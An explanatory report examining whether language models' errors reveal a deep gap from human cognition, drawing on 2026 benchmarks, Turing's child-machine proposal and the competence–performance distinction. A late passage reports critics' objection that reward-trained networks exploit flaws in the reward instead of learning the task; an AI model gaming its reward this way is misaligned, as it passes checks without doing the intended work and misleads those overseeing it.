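# Do the limits of language models show a gulf between machine and human cognition? The evidence and the argument from teaching

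## What is being compared, and what a gulf would be

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next in a text. Its makers usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since the models came into wide use, people have argued over how their abilities compare with those of the human mind, and much of the argument is about the models' mistakes. Models fail at things that people find easy, and many writers conclude that they lack something every human mind has. Others answer that people can do these things only after years of teaching, so a machine's failures prove little if it has not had such teaching.

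Two results from 2026 illustrate the mistakes at issue. In early August OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One of them concerns Ramsey numbers. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, a triangle of a single colour becomes unavoidable once there are enough points. The Ramsey number is the smallest number of points at which that happens, and the new proof shows that it grows faster than exponentially as *k* rises. The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime. In November Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of elementary questions in *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at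 the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from several companies got it wrong.

The failure still held at the end of November 2026, though the models were more unreliable than incapable. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the whole set of questions correctly in a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of a question. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder collection. No model solved more than 27.5% of its counting questions, even with three tries at each, although three human annotators had all solved every one. But Su and colleagues had first removed the questions that models found easy, so this result is weak evidence of how often a model miscounts in daily use. Such gaps also shrink. According to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth,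 2026), the best score at reading a clock face rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year, compared with 89.1% for people.

The evidence of expert ability also needs qualifying. Gowers calls the ten results extraordinarily impressive, but he doubts that models are better than all humans at all of mathematics, because models that good, working at their speed, would already have produced a great many results. OpenAI's better-known claim, a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, came with a formal computer check that does not match the written paper. The mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Even so, it is odd that systems good enough for research mathematics make mistakes about mugs, a profile researchers call "jagged intelligence".

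### How a model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the results, transforms the sum and passes it to the next layer. Training sets the weights, so engineers don't write them by hand.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁). Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this over a corpus of websites, books, articles and code that often contains trillions of words. An algorithm adjusts the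 weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next in the text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the procedure more fully. Many of the strongest models also take in images and sound, which they convert into tokens.

A system trained only to predict words could learn about more than words. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, gives a small example. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia invented a language of 17 tokens for it, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. A "sentence" lists the sixteen squares of the starting position, then the tile that moves at each step, then the full stop once the puzzle is solved. A network trained on such sentences still only predicts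 the next token, but that token is now the next move, so a network that predicted it well from any starting position would be solving the puzzle.

A pretrained model is good at continuing a text but bad at following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, changing its weights again by training it on a smaller, chosen set of material. Some of this training uses pairs of a request and a good response. Some uses reward, where human raters judge the model's outputs and further training makes the sort they prefer more likely. So-called reasoning models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Mathematics suits training by reward because an answer is right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes in explaining how fast the field moved. That may be part of why models progressed so quickly on proofs, but it cannot be the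 only reason, since a count of mugs is also right or wrong.

Most models' weights stop changing once the model is put into use, so a user who corrects a mistake does not change them. Besides its weights, the model can draw on its context window, which is the text it can take into account while answering, including the conversation so far. Within the window, a model can take on a new task from instructions or a few examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Text outside the window is lost unless another program stores it and puts it back.

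A robotics test from November 2026 gives an example of practice under these conditions. The firm Artificial Analysis let nine models steer a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could work out a strategy and save instructions for later. A person who practises a movement can be better at it the next day without writing anything down. Researchers use the term continual learning for a model's ability to keep learning in that way after deployment, retaining what is new without losing what it had already learned.

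### What a child gets instead

A child learns through its body, by handling things, dropping them and falling over, and the words it hears are often about something that it and the speaker are both looking at. The connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about is called grounding. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) illustrates it with the word "tickle", which people learn from a sensation and a language model learns only from other words. The article is about models trained on text alone. Training on pictures has since changed the situation somewhat, but a picture of someone being tickled doesn't supply the sensation either.

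The robot tests give a practical measure of how far today's models are from a child's ease with objects. All nine models steered the humanoid around the packages in a warehouse without moving them, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the models. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised the success rate at standing three bottles upright from five in ten to ten in ten, using the same model.

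Caregivers and, later, teachers spend years teaching a child. They name things, answer questions, notice what the child has misunderstood and try another explanation. School adds reading, arithmetic and the habit of answering test questions. Even questions considered simple can depend on this teaching. For example, another item in the DeepMind set asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Adults find this trivial, but answering it requires knowing what letters and words are, which they were taught.

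But teaching does not account for everything a child can do. Many linguists hold that children arrive at the right grammar without explicit correction, even though the speech they hear would fit many other grammars equally well. These linguists conclude that some of what guides children must be innate. Millière and Buckner point out that large models do not directly challenge this argument, because they are trained on text and code rather than speech, and on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears.

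A comparison between "the model" and "the human" can therefore mean different things. It can compare what a finished model and an educated adult are able to do today, or how much a model learns from its training and a child from its upbringing. A model that needed a thousand lifetimes of reading to reach its abilities can do better than the adult on the first comparison and far worse than the child on the second.

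### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a model miscounts the mugs in a picture. Someone may say that models are worse than people at counting things in pictures. This performance claim is about results on a task, and a fair test can settle it.

A stronger claim is that the model lacks a capacity, meaning an ability that a system can have even when a given test doesn't show it. No score can establish this by itself, because a wrong answer can have other causes. A model that miscounts the mugs may have failed to see them properly, or it may have seen them and added them up wrongly. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, tested models on diagrams to separate these two kinds of error and found that the source of error depended on the model's method. When they reasoned in words, most of the Gemini models read small drawings correctly but then counted wrongly. When the main model under study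 could write a program and had an exact description of the drawing, it counted correctly even on large grids, and reading the drawing became the weak point.

Counting by writing a program is also an example of a third possibility, the different-route claim, which is that a model may do what people do by a process unlike theirs. Its errors may then occur where people don't usually make them. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a version of this claim for the ability to keep track of what other people believe. People vary in how they express that ability, with culture and with neurological differences, so a system that takes in the world so differently from people might express it in yet another way. Mitchell and Krakauer leave room for something similar when they ask whether enormous stores of statistical correlations could serve the same functions as human understanding, or could amount to a new,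 nonhuman kind of understanding.

The last claim is that no amount of training could give a language model the capacity. Researchers were almost evenly split on this in a 2022 survey cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, which asked whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in a nontrivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% did not. The impossibility claim needs an argument about the kind of system a language model is, and a list of errors by present models is not such an argument. Nor is it enough to say that the model was only trained to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores fine-tuning and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. In the 15 puzzle, "it only predicts the next token" would be true even of a network that solved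 every board.

A gulf here means a difference in kind that more training of the same sort would not remove. The performance claim does not imply a gulf, since a model can be worse at a task in the way one pupil is worse than another. Nor does the different-route claim, since people who make it accept that the model has the ability and dispute only how it acquired it. The missing-capacity claim implies a gulf between people and existing models if it means that more of the usual training would leave the capacity missing, though a new design or training method might still close that gulf. The impossibility claim is that nothing could close the gulf as long as the system remained a language model. Much confusion comes from writers who present evidence for the performance claim and then draw a conclusion about missing capacity or impossibility.

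All four claims are about cognition, meaning what a system can do with information, such as perceive, remember, infer, learn and plan. Whether the system also has any experience is a question about consciousness, which its successes and failures at tasks do not by themselves answer.

### Teaching as a reply and as an objection

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, said that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. A researcher at MIT said that he had verified the work on his own computer, but Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, still described the claim as awaiting independent verification. Elon Musk took the announcement as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied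 that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while full self-driving had not arrived after billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also records what one reader answered: technically, the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. (Another objected that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers.)

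LeCun's complaint is about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and the two sides count that experience from different starting points. Their dispute reflects two general positions that go under many names, which this report calls the argument from teaching and the teachability objection. According to the argument from teaching, a machine's failures do not show a missing capacity until it has had something like the teaching a person has had. This argument goes back to Alan Turing's proposal to build a simple learning machine and educate it. According to the teachability objection, the difference between current models and people is precisely that nobody can teach the models as one teaches a child.

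The argument from teaching challenges the inference from the performance claim to the missing-capacity claim, not the scores themselves. Someone who raises the teachability objection can accept that this inference is a bad one for mugs, clocks and laundry, because the objection makes a separate missing-capacity claim, that a current model could not learn from the lessons a child can use. Pointing to the years of lessons behind a human skill therefore does not answer the objection.

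## Turing's child machine and the argument from teaching

Alan Turing made the argument from teaching in three texts between 1947 and 1950, when people still used computers only for jobs they had worked out in detail beforehand. Turing, a British mathematician, had described the general-purpose computer in principle in 1936 and designed a real one, the Automatic Computing Engine, after the war. In February 1947 he lectured on it to the London Mathematical Society. Most of the lecture, which Copeland (2004) reprints in *The Essential Turing*, is about engineering, but near the end Turing discussed an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician, according to the objection, would keep looking for new methods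 until he reached a decision.

Turing replied with a plea for "fair play". Mathematicians also make blunders when they try new methods. We overlook these and give them another chance, but we would probably count the same blunders against a machine. Mathematicians have also had long training, which Turing compared to putting programs into a machine. No one person adds very much to human knowledge, so Turing saw no reason to expect a machine to build up its programs unaided. It would need contact with people to adapt to their standards.

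His 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", also in Copeland's collection, contains the best-known version. Turing wrote that it would be unfair to expect "a machine straight from the factory" to match a university graduate. The graduate has spent twenty years or more among other people, who have changed his behaviour throughout that time, in his teachers' case deliberately. By the end he has many standard routines and can try out new combinations and variations of them. Turing called outside influence that changes how a machine works "interference", and he thought that a human being, in so far as he is a machine, is subject to a great deal of it.

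### Turing's plan for educating a machine

Turing (1950) turned this point about fair comparison into a research proposal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would describe as education. Someone who wants a machine with an adult mind could therefore program a child's mind and educate it. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be easy to write. He guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He thought the initial state was unlikely to be right at the first attempt. Proudfoot explains in *Child machines* that Turing compared changes to the machine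 with genetic mutations and the researcher's choices with natural selection, and hoped that the process would be quicker than evolution.

Turing had already tried to teach a machine of this sort, working it by hand on paper. The "P-type" machine in his 1948 report starts with an incomplete program. It is always in one of *N* numbered situations, and from situation *s* it moves to situation 2*s* or 2*s* + 1, taking the remainder after division by *N*. In some situations a table entry decides between the two, and these entries start blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it fills it in tentatively with a random choice. A signal that Turing called pain erases all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. If the teacher gives pain when the behaviour is wrong and pleasure when it is right, wrong behaviour should become rare. In a small example with five situations,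 the machine soon began repeating the same two actions, and a pain signal broke the cycle.

Turing was disappointed by a larger trial, in which he tried to turn a P-type machine into a universal machine, one that can carry out any program. He succeeded only after adding an external memory. He applied pain continuously and watched the machine's actions for thousands of steps, until he could work out its internal table. He then decided which entries he wanted and used pain and pleasure to set them. Turing admitted that this was not much like teaching a child. It required the teacher to know the pupil's internal workings in detail, and he later said that a child machine's teacher should be someone without that knowledge.

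Reward and punishment also convey very little information. Each carries at most one bit, and a poem contains a great many. Turing joked that a child who could discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" only by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would feel very sore by the time he could recite it. The teacher therefore needs other, "unemotional" channels, such as the P-type machine's input lines that carried neither pleasure nor pain. Turing expected that a machine would need far fewer rewards and punishments once it had learned to obey orders sent over such channels in some language.

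Turing also had to decide how much of a body the machine should have. One option was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable, and in 1948 he preferred a "brain" with sight, speech and hearing at most. To show that a pupil without a normal body could still learn, he cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. He thought her case proved that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Her case does show that a pupil can learn without sight and hearing. But Keller could touch, move and handle things, and her teacher spelled words into her hand, so it doesn't show that a pupil can learn without a body. In 1948 Turing doubted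 that his "brain" could learn languages, because that seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion. He was too pessimistic, since language models write fluently after training on text alone, whatever one concludes about their understanding.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that holds for all machines, educating one is just a form of programming, and the machine can produce only what its teacher put in.

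Turing had answered a version of this in the 1947 lecture. He agreed that a machine follows its instructions, but pointed out that these can include instructions for changing the instructions. After running for some time, such a machine might have altered its program beyond recognition and still be doing useful work, perhaps more efficiently and in a way nobody had foreseen. Turing compared it to a pupil who learns much from his master and adds much more by his own work, and he felt that one would have to regard such a machine as showing intelligence. He conceded that the ability to alter its own program was only a mechanism for learning and would not achieve much by itself.

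In 1950 Turing replied that the objection applies to people too, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. Proudfoot gives the example of mathematicians, whose training is much like programming, though nobody concludes from this that they are incapable of anything new. This answers anyone who thinks that instruction rules out originality, since people would then lack it too, but it doesn't show that any machine is original. Turing's colleague Max Newman said at a Manchester seminar in 1949 that logic could not settle the matter and that people would have to work on it experimentally, according to the notes published as Turing and others, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. The experimental evidence now favours Turing. No engineer can have put the 2026 proof about Ramsey numbers into OpenAI's system, because nobody had such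 a proof.

### The argument in steps

Turing did not lay his argument out as premises. Applied to a particular task, such as reading a clock, it can take this form:

1. People can do the task only because they have had years of teaching and other experience.
2. The machine has not had comparable teaching.
3. If people also need teaching to do a task, and a machine without comparable teaching fails at it, the failure does not show that the machine lacks anything an untaught person has.
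4. Therefore the machine's failure does not show that it lacks anything an untaught person has.

An untaught person cannot read a clock either, but has the capacity to learn. The machine's failure leaves open whether it has that capacity too. The argument therefore counts only against someone who infers from the failure that the machine could never learn.

Some human abilities depend on teaching more than others. Turing thought that definite circuits in the brain control breathing, sneezing and following a moving object with the eyes, and probably also the simpler analysis of shapes and sounds. He attributed the more intellectual activities to training, reasoning that French and English speakers differ in their training and not in how the language parts of their brains developed. This example shows that training determines which language a child speaks, but not that training alone enables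 a child to speak. Many linguists think that the ability to speak also depends heavily on inborn structure.

Another of Turing's examples suggests that a learner needs both teaching and the right structure. He wrote that if a wolf were born with a human cortex, the cortex would be virtually useless to it unless something organised it. But no schooling will teach an ordinary wolf to talk. The argument from teaching is consistent with this, because it requires only that teaching be necessary, not that it be sufficient. A machine may therefore fail because it lacks lessons or because it lacks the structure that makes lessons work, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone. Experiments suggest that infants have some basic knowledge of objects with hardly any teaching. Where infants need so little teaching, a lack of lessons does not excuse a machine's failure.

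The claim that the machine is untaught was plainly true in 1948 and is much harder to defend now. A network with random weights is untaught, but a finished language model has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including textbooks and worked examples. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025), answering students on his course page *2a. Turing, A.M. (1950) Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, says that language models pass the verbal Turing test by cheating, with "crib-notes" that no human could match. If he is right, fair play also requires caution about a model's successes. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, recalls Turing's remark that examiners use oral examinations to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Such an examination depends on questions the candidate has not prepared for, and these are hard to find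 for a model that has processed much of the web.

Pretraining differs from teaching because nobody notices what the model has misunderstood and tries another explanation. A corpus can also contain thousands of remarks about clocks but very little practice at reading them, so a model may get more instruction than it needs in one task and none in another. Anyone who uses the argument from teaching to explain a failure should say which lesson is missing, so that others can supply it and see whether the failure goes away. If a defender answers every unsuccessful lesson by saying it was the wrong one, the claim cannot be tested.

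A stone is also untaught. It fails every arithmetic test, and by the reasoning above its failures do not show that it lacks anything an untaught child has. Strictly, this is correct, because we deny that stones can learn arithmetic on the grounds that nothing we do to a stone changes it in the way lessons change a child, not on the grounds of test results. On its own, the argument removes one reason for thinking that a machine lacks a capacity, but gives no reason for thinking that the machine is any better off than the stone. To support the hope that an educated machine would succeed, one has to add that the machine can learn from teaching.

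Turing saw the need for this premise and spent much of the 1948 report trying to support it. He described networks of simple units with random connections and claimed that a large enough network of one type could do any required job, given the right initial settings. He did not prove this, and even a proof would have left a gap, because the right settings can exist even if no course of teaching leads to them. In the P-type trial, he tried to find such a course.

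### Attempts to bring up a machine

Others soon built machines that learned, and Proudfoot traces several of them to Turing's influence. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program for a Cambridge computer that imitated a small child on a shopping trip. It learned which simulated shops stocked which goods and could later go straight to the right one. Donald Michie, who had discussed the child machine with Turing at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, built a noughts-and-crosses machine in the 1960s that improved with training. His laboratory's Freddy robots learned to put blocks together to make a toy. Unlike a stone, these machines could clearly learn, but each learned only within the narrow range its builder had prepared. Many researchers then turned to expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's knowledge of one area, and Michie complained that they had neglected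 Turing's idea.

The idea of a machine with a body came back in the 1990s, when Rodney Brooks began a project to build Cog, a robot with a head, torso, arms, cameras and microphones. Because many people helped train Cog to reach for objects or play with toys, its engineers often did not know quite what was going on inside it, as Turing had expected of a machine's teacher. Developmental robotics, the field that grew up around such projects, aims to build a robot that acquires an infant's social abilities gradually, much as an infant does.

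One of its products is Diego-san, a robot toddler from Javier Movellan's laboratory in San Diego. It learned to reach towards objects and move them to its mouth. When an object was far away and the mother was present, it made vigorous movements, and when the object was close it made more precise ones. Movellan considers this the very beginning of gesturing. The researchers programmed the timing of the robot's smiles. They had found that an infant times its smiles to keep its mother smiling for as long as possible while smiling as little as possible itself. People reacted to the robot as the mothers had reacted to the infants. This is evidence about infants and human observers, but because the robot did not learn the timing, it is not evidence that a machine can acquire such behaviour through upbringing.

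People talk baby talk to Kismet, a robot head with childlike features made by Cynthia Breazeal, and apologise for disturbing it, but Proudfoot denies that it smiles. In her view, a smile is part of a fluid sequence of expressions, occurs in fitting circumstances and goes with other behaviour of a happy person. Kismet's expressions meet none of these conditions. She sees no reason why a machine could never smile, but she concludes that developmental robotics is still far from a machine with an infant's social intelligence. The robots she discusses all predate today's language models. Combining language models with robots has not closed the gap so far, judging by the nine models that failed to get any laundry into a washing machine in November 2026.

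### Objections from philosophers and critics

Some critics deny the added premise. In *The Feasibility of Turing's Child-Machine*, González Fernández (2025) argues that no machine running only on algorithms could grow into an adult mind, because adults can look inward and reflect critically on the rules they are following. He argues that a program told to find two odd numbers whose sum is odd will search for ever, whereas a person will realise that the task makes no sense and stop. He connects this with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book but understands none of it.

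The odd-number example shows a weakness of one program, not of programs in general. Any two odd numbers have the form 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, so their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even. A program that looks for proofs as well as examples can find this and stop. No program can tell in every case whether a search will end, but it doesn't follow that people can, and Turing's 1947 plea for fair play applies here too. Turing also expected that, late in its education, a machine might keep a record of its earlier states and so begin to remember what its thoughts had been. González Fernández would probably answer that such a record involves no conscious insight. But whether a machine can revise its methods is a separate question from whether it experiences anything while doing so, and he moves between the two in his argument.

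His main target is also classical AI, in which programmers write the rules, so his argument needs more work before it applies to networks that acquire their abilities in training. Rapaport is more hopeful about the wider project. He finds no generally accepted argument that any essential part of cognition, except possibly conscious experience, is beyond computation. That is a good reason to reject claims that machine cognition is impossible, but it isn't evidence that teaching a particular machine will work.

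Kesting (2025), in *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children*, rejects the comparison of machines to children, which chatbots have made popular again. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine likened the company's LaMDA model to a child of seven or eight when he claimed that it was sentient, and the writer Hannah Silva has set her toddler's speech beside a language model's output. Kesting considers such analogies influential but false. She objects that in Turing's notebook image, an adult fills a child's empty pages from outside, whereas real children learn through conversation and sometimes invent words that they then teach to their parents. This is a fair criticism of the image, but it applies less to Turing's whole plan, in which pupil and teacher communicate in both directions and the pupil has to acquire "initiative" as well as discipline. It applies much better to pretraining, since a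 corpus cannot respond to the learner.

### Turing's scheme and today's training

Building a language model most resembles Turing's plan at the start. Training begins from random weights, so the network has very little built-in knowledge and a great deal of structure that learning can change. Developers also compare designs and keep those that learn well, as Turing expected his experimenter to do.

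Turing expected the machine's education to take about as much work as a child's, but pretraining takes far more material than any upbringing. It is also doubtful whether pretraining counts as education in his sense. It has no teacher, so it resembles what he called "other experience", but much of the material was written by people trying to explain something.

Developers have also reversed the order of instruction. Turing planned to start with rewards and punishments and use them to teach the machine to obey a language. A language model learns language first and receives most of its reward afterwards, in fine-tuning. This avoids the difficulty with "Casabianca", because in pretraining the network receives a correction at every token that includes the right answer, whereas a P-type machine's pain signal indicates only that something was wrong. Learning language first also allows another kind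 of teaching. Proudfoot reports Michie's 2001 view that a child machine must understand enough language to be "educable, both by example and by precept". Today's models partly meet this condition through in-context learning.

Training by human ratings is the closest thing to Turing's pleasure and pain. The raters don't need to know how the network works inside, which is how Turing wanted it. But the learner can't tell from a rating alone what was wrong with a poor answer, a drawback he pointed out. When a model is rewarded for correctly solving mathematical problems, it can also learn from its own attempts without a person judging each one. This is closer to the independent learning Turing expected of a machine that had grown up.

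The P-type machine had a counterpart to the difference between weights and context. Signals on its "unemotional" lines affected what it did next but did not change the entries in its table. Only pleasure and pain could make an entry permanent or erase it. Similarly, a user's explanation enters a language model's context without changing its weights. But the teacher of a P-type machine could keep giving pleasure and pain for as long as the machine ran. With most language models, that kind of teaching ends when the model goes into use, unless the developer trains a new version. Turing's graduate, at the corresponding point, is just beginning to try new combinations of what his teachers gave him, and he will remember which of them worked. A deployed model can try new combinations too, but it does not usually keep the results beyond its context window. People who raise the teachability objection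 have this difference in mind when they say that a model's schooling is unlike a child's.

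## When does a failure show that a capacity is missing?

Models and people can both fail a test for reasons unrelated to what they have learned or could learn. Linguists and psychologists allow for this with a distinction that Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, the knowledge behind an ability, and performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may panic and do badly in an exam, while one who doesn't know it may do well by cheating.

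*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines performance and competence without assuming that a machine knows anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour on a task matches some standard of success. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions, in which nothing unrelated to the capacity gets in the way. Conditions are also unfair if they let a model succeed by luck. For example, if the correct answers in a test happen to be very common words, a model may produce them without having worked anything out. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a similar definition by Harding and Sharadin, who hold that a model has a capability if, in appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Reliability comes in degrees. The best models got most of DeepMind's elementary questions right but were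 less dependable over repeated attempts, so whether we say they can answer such questions is partly a matter of convention.

Both definitions leave open which conditions are fair. If a model's defenders could decide this after seeing the result, they could explain away any failure, just as a defender of the argument from teaching could always say that the lesson was the wrong one. To excuse a failure, the model's defenders need to name the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it.

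### What else can make a model fail

An auxiliary factor is something other than the capacity being tested that can cause a failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions several that affect language models, including prompt format, how text is split into tokens, context length and output limits. Context length matters because a model cannot answer a question about part of a document that falls outside its context window.

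In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a program splits "unhappiness" into the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness", and the network receives only their identifying numbers, 359, 71 and 66291. The number 66291 does not show that "appiness" contains two *p*'s. To count them, a model must have learned the token's spelling in training, whereas a person can look at the letters. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model cannot count, or only that it does not know how the token is spelled. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by putting spaces between the letters, so that each letter is likely to become its own token.

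A model can also fail because of the format of a question. Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked models which sentence was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences, without asking it anything. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Hu and Frank concluded that the question adds a separate task, judging sentences, to the ability they wanted to measure, and Millière and Rathkopf agree. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar example from a test of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. A model that has only been through pretraining may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the correct continuation of the story a higher probability than the wrong one. Which task counts as extra, though, depends on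 what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants a model to mark essays, explicit judgement is the ability that matters.

Limits on output matter because a model produces each token in a single pass through its layers. Theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one pass. If the model may write out intermediate steps, it gets another pass for every token and can use what it has already written. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to letting a student use pen and paper. They cite a study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the same model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it could write more before answering.

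A model can also benefit from extra computation without putting it into words. Geiping and colleagues built one that repeats part of its internal computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". Its weights did not change, so the early mistake did not mean it couldn't solve the problem.

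A missing tool can have the same effect, though it is often hard to tell the tool from the capacity. Letter puzzles are a disputed case. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a reordered alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which the models could not do reliably without a program to do the counting. A person with the new alphabet on the page can count along it.

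Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the result. Giving the model a program that counts would test this, because a model with no grasp of analogy would still fail. But even if they are right, the failure showed a real gap in the model's abilities, since a model that needs a program to count letters cannot count them reliably by itself. Lewis and Mitchell would then have mistaken a problem with counting for a problem with analogy.

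Sometimes the obstacle to good performance is inside the network. Nanda and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A network could already contain a general method of adding and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the method. Its results improved once further training removed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf treat this as competence without performance, because the general method exists and researchers can isolate it. They reject the objection that such a competence is merely fragile, but the objection seems stronger for a finished model than they allow. They define competence as the capacity to succeed in a fair test, and if the interference occurs however one puts the question, no fair test would bring the ability out.

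### Fair comparisons with people

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks how to tell whether an unhumanlike error reflects a deep difference in capacity or only a superficial one. He recommends making comparisons "species-fair" by taking machines' constraints into account, as comparative psychologists try to do for animals.

Sometimes a system seems to lack a capacity because the test limits the answers it can give. Networks that label photographs have to choose each label from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that a pattern looks like nothing in particular. The networks therefore give definite labels even to patterns that look like rubbish to people, and critics had taken this as a sign that the networks see nothing as we do. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people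 also had to choose from a list, and they could predict the network's labels with high accuracy.

Testers may also prepare people better than they prepare models. Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and models could make a verb agree with its subject when nested clauses separated the two, and people did better. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nested clauses than the people had been given.

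This result slightly supports the argument from teaching, because the models failed only while they had less instruction than the people. But a handful of examples can hardly have taught a model English grammar. They probably made the task clear, as the instructions had for the people. We should not expect equally small lessons to remove failures that have nothing to do with misunderstanding the task.

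Human scores also measure performance. *H-ARC* (2024) reports how people do on a collection of abstract reasoning puzzles and warns that the average depends on who took the test and under what conditions. The participants were paid workers recruited online, and higher pay for correct answers or more time pressure might have changed their score. "Human level" on a test like this therefore describes how particular people did under particular conditions, which differs from what a person could in principle work out.

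Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. For example, researchers have tested children in a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and then overlooked how much the caregiver may have helped the children. Buckner finds the same bias in four common criticisms of neural networks, including the criticism that their decisions are opaque. Human decisions can be opaque too. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose between options, and after a distraction the experimenter hands them the one they rejected. Most then give reasons for having chosen it, often without noticing the swap.

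Critics also object that a network trained by reward will exploit a flaw in the reward without learning the intended task. Buckner answers that people do this too, such as players of the video game *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few points. He also disputes the usual estimates of how few examples people need to learn, and the claim that only networks can be fooled by doctored images.

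These replies rebut the claim that a flaw proves a fundamental difference when people have the flaw too, but they do not show that people have it to the same degree or for the same reason. Buckner says he is not trying to establish a deep similarity between networks and human minds, and his article covers vision and games but not language. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar. Linguists commonly ignore people's slips when they describe what people know about their language, so it would be unfair to expect near-perfect scores from a model. Researchers can discount such errors in both people and models if there is reason to think something other than grammar causes them, or count them in both under matched conditions.

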